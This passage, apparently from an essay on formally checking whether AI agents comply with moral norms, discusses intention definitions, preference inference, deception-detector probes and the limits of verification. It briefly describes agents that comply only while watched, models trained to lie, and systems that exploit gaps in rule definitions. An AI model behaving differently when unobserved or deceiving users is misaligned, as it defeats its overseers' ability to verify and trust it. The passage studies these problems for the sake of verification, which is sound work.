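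Pruss (2020) also prefers to widen the norm, but separately for each prohibition, dividing it into a part that the agent must intend and a part that need only be true or known. For murder, the agent might have to intend a certain arrangement of someone's body and know that the person is innocent and cannot live in that arrangement. Under that definition, explorers who want the fat man in small pieces commit murder without intending his death as such. The traditional definition of lying already has this form, since Karl must intend the traveller to believe his statement but need only believe, not intend, that it is false.

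Pruss does not expect a general recipe for dividing a prohibition in this way, and none of the other proposals supplies an uncontested rule for choosing variables. According to the encyclopedia, no clear resolution has emerged. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* argues that the strongest version of the objection may be a dilemma, which remains unsolved.

### The alternative that the man turned down

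The reference set, meaning the acts we compare with the agent's act, raises a similar problem. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man choosing between two jobs. Both pay $1,000, which is worth 5 to him, and working subtracts 1. The first job also impresses his girlfriend, which is worth 3, and the second pleases his parents, which is worth 2. He takes the first, for a total of 7. Under their definition, he intends the smallest set of outcomes that would raise the alternative's value to at least 7 if he were certain to get them either way.

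| | Compared with no job | Compared with the second job |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative as it is | 0 | 6 |
| He gets the $1,000 anyway | 5 | 6 |
| His girlfriend is impressed anyway | 3 | 9 |
| Both happen anyway | 8 | 9 |
| What he intends | to earn the money and impress her | only to impress her |

If the default is not working, he intends to earn the money. If the default is the second job, because everyone expected him to take it, he would have earned the money either way, so he intends only to impress his girlfriend. He would violate a norm against taking such a job for the money only in the first case.

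Two more of their examples count against the obvious ways of choosing the reference set once and for all. In one, an agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of new shoes, save only George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to the outcome's value for the agent, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1, so saving George is worth 9 and saving Tom and Jim is worth 8.5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, we find an intention to save George but none to protect the shoes. We find the intention to protect the shoes only if the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim.

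Comparing the act with every alternative gives the wrong result in the other example. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme costs 1. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8. If the five schools were certain anyway, the second programme would be worth 9, more than the first, so by this test he intends only the schools. If the first programme is compared only with doing nothing, he intends both the schools and the clinics, which is surely right.

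Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including acts that are appropriate from some recognisable viewpoint, such as the cheapest act or the one that is best for society. They accept that people may disagree about which acts these are.

### Beliefs the agent should have had

A modeller can mathematically replace the agent's beliefs with better ones, and this can change the verdict. Suppose the person at the lever thinks the side track is a dead end, but a map on the wall shows that it is a loop. Under the person's own beliefs, not pulling the lever would be worth −6 if the trolley hit the man anyway, because the five would die too. The person therefore does not intend the hit under those beliefs, but does under the beliefs they would have formed by reading the map.

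Intention should surely be judged by the agent's own beliefs, since someone who thinks the track is a dead end doesn't plan to stop a trolley with the man's body. The beliefs the agent should have had matter when deciding whether to blame them for not reading the map. A formal definition can easily lose this distinction. Beckers explains the usual condition on responsibility as requiring that the agent should have been able to foresee the result, but states the formal condition in terms of what the agent believes. Both versions excuse a hotel guest who switches on a light and causes a short circuit. If the guest overlooked a warning beside the switch, the formal version still excuses them, but the usual one may not.

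Small differences in the agent's own beliefs can matter as well. Suppose the person is 90% sure that the track is a loop and otherwise expects the trolley to leave the main line for good. If the trolley were going to hit the man anyway, not pulling the lever would be worth 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−6) = −1.5. This is less than −1, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the person does not intend the hit, despite thinking it very likely that the man's body will stop the trolley. That looks more like a flaw in the definition than a fact about the person. (If pulling the lever also took an effort worth 1, it would be worth −2, and the intention would return.)

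### A robustness check on the loop

Defenders of formal models can reply that these choices need not be arbitrary. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out that judgments of causation and blameworthiness also depend on the model, and they give reasons for their own choices of reference set. A modeller can publish the variables, reference set, probabilities and utilities, with reasons for them, so that critics know what to dispute. Anyone can then rerun the test with other defensible choices and see which verdicts stay the same.

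In the loop case, the reference set needs no checking because the only alternative is not to pull the lever. The table varies the other two choices.

| Variables | Belief that the track is a loop | Intends the hit? | Intends the death? | Intends to stop the trolley? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | certain | yes | no | yes |
| Merged | certain | no such variable | yes | yes |
| Separate | 90% | no | no | yes |
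| Merged | 90% | no such variable | no | yes |

Counting the man's death as −4 instead of −1 changes none of these answers. The check would therefore report that the intention to stop the trolley is robust and that the verdict about the death is not. For an agent who is certain about the loop, it would attribute the disagreement to one choice, whether being hit and dying are separate variables. If the norm forbids intentional killing, the checker should give no verdict until someone defends one of the two models. The agent violates Quinn's norm in both models, so under that norm nobody has to settle the question about variables. But adopting Quinn's norm for that reason would be a moral decision, and it would also mean accepting the norm's verdict on Jack and Sam's case.

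A robustness check also covers only the models someone includes. The finding that the agent did not intend the death appears robust if a developer leaves out the merged model. If a critic insists on including a model in which the bomber's victims need only seem dead, no finding that he intended to kill them is robust. The inspectors should therefore agree on the list of models before they see the results, which requires at least a rough view of which harms are too close to model separately.

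## What a proof of compliance leaves open

If the inspectors agree on their list of models and reach the same verdict with every model, they have proved something about the models. Concluding that an agent acted morally takes several more steps. For example, the proof about the village's talking guide showed that the guide never says the bridge is safe while "rotten" is on its list of beliefs. Anyone who infers from this that the guide treated this morning's traveller well also assumes that "rotten" is on the list when the beams are rotten, that the formula expresses what the village wanted, that the machine at the bridge matches the model, and that the village's norm is a good one. If the inspectors can't read the agent's goals, they also have to infer its intention from its behaviour.

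### Three explanations of Karl

Karl tells every traveller that the bridge is safe, and we conclude that he wants to mislead them. This conclusion assumes that Karl is reasonably good at getting what he wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what we can infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into two parts. The reward function *R* scores each act in each situation by how much the agent wants it. The planner *p* turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the agent if *p*(*R*) exactly matches the agent's behaviour.

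Here are three pairs that are compatible with what Karl does when the beams are rotten:

| Reward for saying "safe" | Reward for saying "unsafe" | Planner | What Karl says |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward | "safe" |
| −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward | "safe" |
| 0 | 0 | Say "safe" whatever the rewards are | "safe" |

In the first row, Karl wants to mislead travellers. In the second, he wants to warn them but always does the opposite of what he wants. In the third, he wants nothing and speaks out of habit. The third planner would produce the same behaviour with any reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

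More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The behavioural test of intention therefore depends on assuming that the agent is optimal. Suppose we guarantee that the traveller will believe the bridge is safe, and Karl stops speaking. His behaviour is equally consistent with wanting the false belief and choosing well, or with having all his rewards reversed and always choosing the worst option.

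The obvious reply is that the second and third explanations are absurd and we should prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the rewards and one for the planner, so the two are about equally simple. As for the third, a program for any compatible pair already contains everything needed to compute the agent's behaviour. A short addition turns it into a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces that behaviour. Pairs of this kind are therefore always close to the simplest possible. (This holds for reasonable programming languages. One could design a language in which any chosen pair has a program one character long.)

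Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would find reasonable is more complex than these odd ones. For instance, it would have to specify how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that nobody has yet found a simple method for separating people's aims from their mistakes. Their case isn't conclusive, because human behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest program that generates it might use the same aims and biases. But the point about minus signs does not depend on the conjecture. At best, the first Karl is simpler than the second by a few characters, and in another programming language the second might be simpler.

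Even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour may reveal little about its goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that if a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent can reveal at most one bit of information about its goal. Identifying one of a hundred equally likely goals takes about 6.6 bits. Karl may want a share of the toll, be acting out of spite or be trying to win a bet, and in each case we hear only "safe". A checker needs to know only whether he intended to mislead, and one bit would be enough for that. But the one bit we get, whether someone says "safe" or "unsafe", distinguishes Karl from the villagers who warn travellers and not from Ruth, who also says "safe".

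Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, argue more generally that an agent's compliance while it is observed cannot show whether it would comply unobserved.

### Adding assumptions or looking inside

People constantly judge each other's aims and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The paper calls these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them.

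In the comments on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a critic argues that such assumptions are easy to find. The critic picked up a knife and made a sandwich, and says this is surely reason enough to reject any theory that the critic wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong replies that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a huge number remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He says that adding enough examples to exclude all the wrong ones amounts to writing the answer by hand. Another commenter suggests looking for a simple reward function that the agent is good at achieving, but admits that this tends to pick out intermediate goals, so Bob might appear to want the fire for its own sake.

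Armstrong's reply is a serious problem for a program meant to learn everything a person values, but a compliance checker has a narrower task. If we assume that Karl usually does what serves his aims, only the first row of the table is left. This could be wrong on a particular occasion, since a nervous villager may blurt out the wrong word, so anyone who publishes the verdict should publish the assumption with it.

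An agent's competence can also reveal what it knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel about agents that can pursue a large enough family of goals with many steps. From such an agent's behaviour alone, an algorithm can extract the probabilities of what happens next in its environment. The error is at most proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of subgoals in a sequence. But the theorem concerns agents whose picture of the world is accurate, and Ruth is cleared because hers is inaccurate.

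Another option is to look inside the agent. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list strong assumptions under which behavioural experiments could in principle identify a goal: the agent sees everything, maximises utility and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter can design those environments. They doubt that language-model agents meet them.

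Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, as it moved through small mazes towards a goal square. Some mazes contained a key but no door. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Getting the key may have been one of the agent's goals, or the agent may have been repeating a pattern in which keys open doors. The researchers also trained probes, small programs that decode information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

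This kind of evidence could distinguish Ruth from Karl. It can help tell a bad move based on a wrong map from one made for another reason. But a probe that locates the goal square in the agent's map doesn't show that the agent wants to get there.

Testing a probe for intent requires examples where the intent is already known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples. Their example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may intend its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely.

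Language models make labelling harder. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. A model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. Sometimes a prompt seems to change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. One could instead look only for statements the model believes to be false, which fits the definition of lying that leaves out intention. This still requires knowing the model's beliefs. Smith and colleagues think that attributing beliefs and goals to current language models is difficult at best, and that the evidence may not determine a single answer.

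### What "kill" refers to

If an agent stores its intentions explicitly, nobody has to guess them, but those intentions may guarantee very little about its behavior. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, imagines an agent with a component that can output only G, for choosing a good action, or B, for choosing a bad one. The developers build the component to always output G and can easily prove that it does. The agent then has provably good intentions, but its actions depend on the rest of the program.

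Serious designs put much more into the component that makes decisions, including beliefs, goals and rules. Jilk's example is a system with the mandate "never kill a human". Suppose that it can reliably distinguish humans from everything else. It still needs a definition of "kill", and its designers could provide one in two ways:

- They could list methods of killing, with their weapons and poisons. No such list is ever complete, and a system that gains something from a death will find a method that isn't on it.
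- They could use a general rule, such as "do not be the cause of a human's death". Everything then depends on what the system counts as a cause.

Formal definitions of causation help with the general rule, but they apply to a model that somebody has already written. Suppose a delivery robot parks across a fire exit, the building burns that night, and someone who cannot get out dies. The checker can find that the robot caused the death only if the model has an equation linking parked robots to people who cannot get out. Without that equation, the checker can prove that the robot never kills anyone. The proof is valid, but it shows only that the robot never does anything that counts as killing in the model.

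The same problem affects simpler words. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the true-or-false statements a logic needs. The village might decide that a beam is rotten if it bends more than two centimetres under a cart. If a beam bends 1.9 centimetres, the guide will call the bridge safe and fully comply with its formula. A program also usually has to settle on one meaning for a word, even when the word's ordinary meaning varies with context.

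Jilk accepts that formal methods can be useful for systems in narrow, regulated domains. The bridge guide is one, because "rotten" has to apply to only a few beams, and a carpenter can check the sensor's readings against the wood. Nobody can make such a check for every situation in which a general-purpose agent might kill someone.

### Verification and validation

In engineering, verification means checking whether a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking whether those requirements are what people want, and whether the finished system behaves as intended where they will use it. Model checking is a form of verification, so it cannot show that the formula expressing the requirements is wrong.

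Charisi and colleagues give an unintended example when they report that Germany's transport ministry planned a policy for self-driving cars in which "property damage takes always precedence over personal injury". The ministry presumably meant that a car should hit a parked van to avoid hitting a pedestrian. But a programmer could read "precedence" as a ranking of what to protect. A model checker would then prove that the car built on that reading always hits the pedestrian to spare the van.

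Anyone who watched the car in a simulator would notice the mistake at once, and much of validation consists of trying cases like this. Charisi and colleagues also discuss a more formal version, the ethical Turing test, in which a system and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas. The system passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. The test checks the meaning of the requirements as well as the program, but it covers only the dilemmas someone thought of and relies on the ethicist to judge them correctly.

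Jilk argues that nobody can fully validate rules for an agent that acts in the physical world, because that would mean working out the consequences of every permitted act. Doing so requires a complete model of physics and, harder still, of how people react. This rules out certainty but still allows reasonable confidence, which engineers get for ordinary bridges from load tests and safety margins, without predicting everything that might cross them.

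Jilk proves that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether it always follows a given set of rules (provided that the rules forbid something and always permit at least one act). For example, a guide might tell the truth until some calculation finishes, and lie from then on. To verify that it never lies, we would need to know whether the calculation ever finishes, and no method can determine this for all calculations.

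Particular agents can still be easy to check, as the talking guide was with its eight cases. Engineers can also put a filter, similar to Neufeld's supervisor, between an agent and its motors or speakers to block every forbidden act. If the rules are computable, they can verify the filter once and leave it in place while the agent learns. The filter then has to define "forbidden" correctly.

### Judging an individual by a class

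Even a good model describes a kind of agent, and someone has to decide that a particular agent is of that kind. According to da Rocha Costa, this is true of all moral judgment. Ines builds her moral model of Karl from whatever she happens to observe, so it is never complete. It therefore describes the whole class of people who resemble him in the respects she has recorded. When she uses it to judge him, she presumes that he has all the features of that class. Da Rocha Costa calls this presumption a prejudice.

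Suppose that in Ines's model, any villager who has heard the carpenter's warning and still calls the bridge safe is a liar. Otto heard the warning, but he inspected the wrong beams, found them sound and called the bridge safe. Ines blames him for lying, although he believed what he said. She may then distrust everyone else she puts in the same class. In the cases that da Rocha Costa describes as moral prejudice, the judge relies on what he or she considers typical of a person's group instead of what that person did.

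The miller, who saw Otto under the bridge, has a different model. If he and Ines both claim that their model of Otto is objectively true, at least one of them is wrong, but neither can tell which from their own model.

This argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than it may seem. Every description leaves something out, often something irrelevant to the norm. Ines's model doesn't record anyone's shoe size, and this makes no difference to her verdicts. She misjudged Otto because the model also left out what he believed.

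A proof about software can cover an exactly defined class of machines, those that run the program under the conditions the proof assumes. Applying the proof to a particular machine presumes only that the machine belongs to that class. A recent update or mud on a sensor could make that false, so someone has to inspect the machine. Learning makes it harder to say which machines belong in the same class. The driving systems d1 and d2 had the same options and the same utility function, but a verdict on one could not be applied to the other.

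### Bad norms and mixed motives

Even if the guide at the bridge complies with its norm, the norm may be a bad one. If the village requires the guide to praise the bridge to everybody because the tolls pay for the church roof, a model checker can prove perfect compliance. Charisi and colleagues observe that anyone who picks a set of principles for a machine settles long-standing philosophical disputes in an ad hoc way, and that people in different regions may disagree about whether the same conduct is ethical.

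A norm may also be sound but incomplete. A guide that stays silent while a traveller walks onto rotten beams still complies with the norm against lying. Sometimes the right act even breaks the norm. Many people think, for example, that it is right to lie to a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim.

An agent may comply with a good norm and still deserve no credit for it. Philosophers say that an act has moral worth if the agent deserves credit for doing it. On Kant's view, this requires doing the act because it is right. Kant's example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does nothing wrong, but his honesty has no moral worth. Similarly, Karl might warn a traveller about the beams only because the carpenter is standing beside him. Checking his words, his beliefs and even his intention to inform the traveller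 would reveal nothing wrong. To assess the moral worth of the warning, the checker would also need to know why he complied. Da Rocha Costa's rule for praise does not include this condition, so it would allow Ines to praise him.

Charisi and colleagues hold that a machine's motivation to behave ethically is always external, because it can be traced to the machine's design. If so, a machine's compliance may never have moral worth. But people also get much of their morality from parents and teachers, and we don't usually think this makes their honesty worthless. Where a motive came from seems to be a different question from whether the agent now acts on it.

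For some purposes, moral worth hardly matters. Baum and colleagues argue that if no gain could justify breaking a norm, the designers of an AI agent should make violations impossible where they can. Refraining from a violation is then no achievement, and nobody needs to establish that the agent refrains for the right reasons. If the village locks a gate whenever the beams are rotten, Karl's lies can't send anyone onto the bridge, so the traveller survives, though nobody would praise Karl for it.

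### Why check anyway

Most of these gaps also affect ordinary moral judgment. Someone who condemns Karl without formalism still infers his aims from what he does, relies on vague words and applies norms that could be wrong. Formal checking makes people write these assumptions down. If the miller thinks two centimetres is too generous a limit for a beam, he can find the line that contains it and propose another number.

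Formal checking also makes verdicts repeatable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people assessed their own values, and in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A model checker that completes its search returns the same verdict on the same inputs, whoever runs it. The verdict may still be wrong, but when someone discovers an error, they can change one input at a time to find out which was responsible.

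A counterexample is useful even to people who distrust the model. A proof applies to the real guide only if all its assumptions are true, but anyone can try a counterexample on the guide itself. The village could test the original guide's counterexample by emptying the toll box, putting a rotten beam under the sensor and asking about the bridge. If the guide says "safe", the fault is real, however crude the model was. Otherwise, the village has learned where the model is wrong.

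A check can also be useful if it covers only part of a system. Charisi and colleagues think that complete formal verification of complex systems is probably unrealistic, but that engineers can still prove properties of core parts and outputs and test the rest. If the makers state clearly how far the checking went, a regulator or user can decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The guide's makers might state that they have proved it never calls the bridge safe while it believes the beams are rotten, that "rotten" means bending more than two centimetres, that a carpenter tested the sensor on forty beams, and that the guide does not warn people who don't ask.
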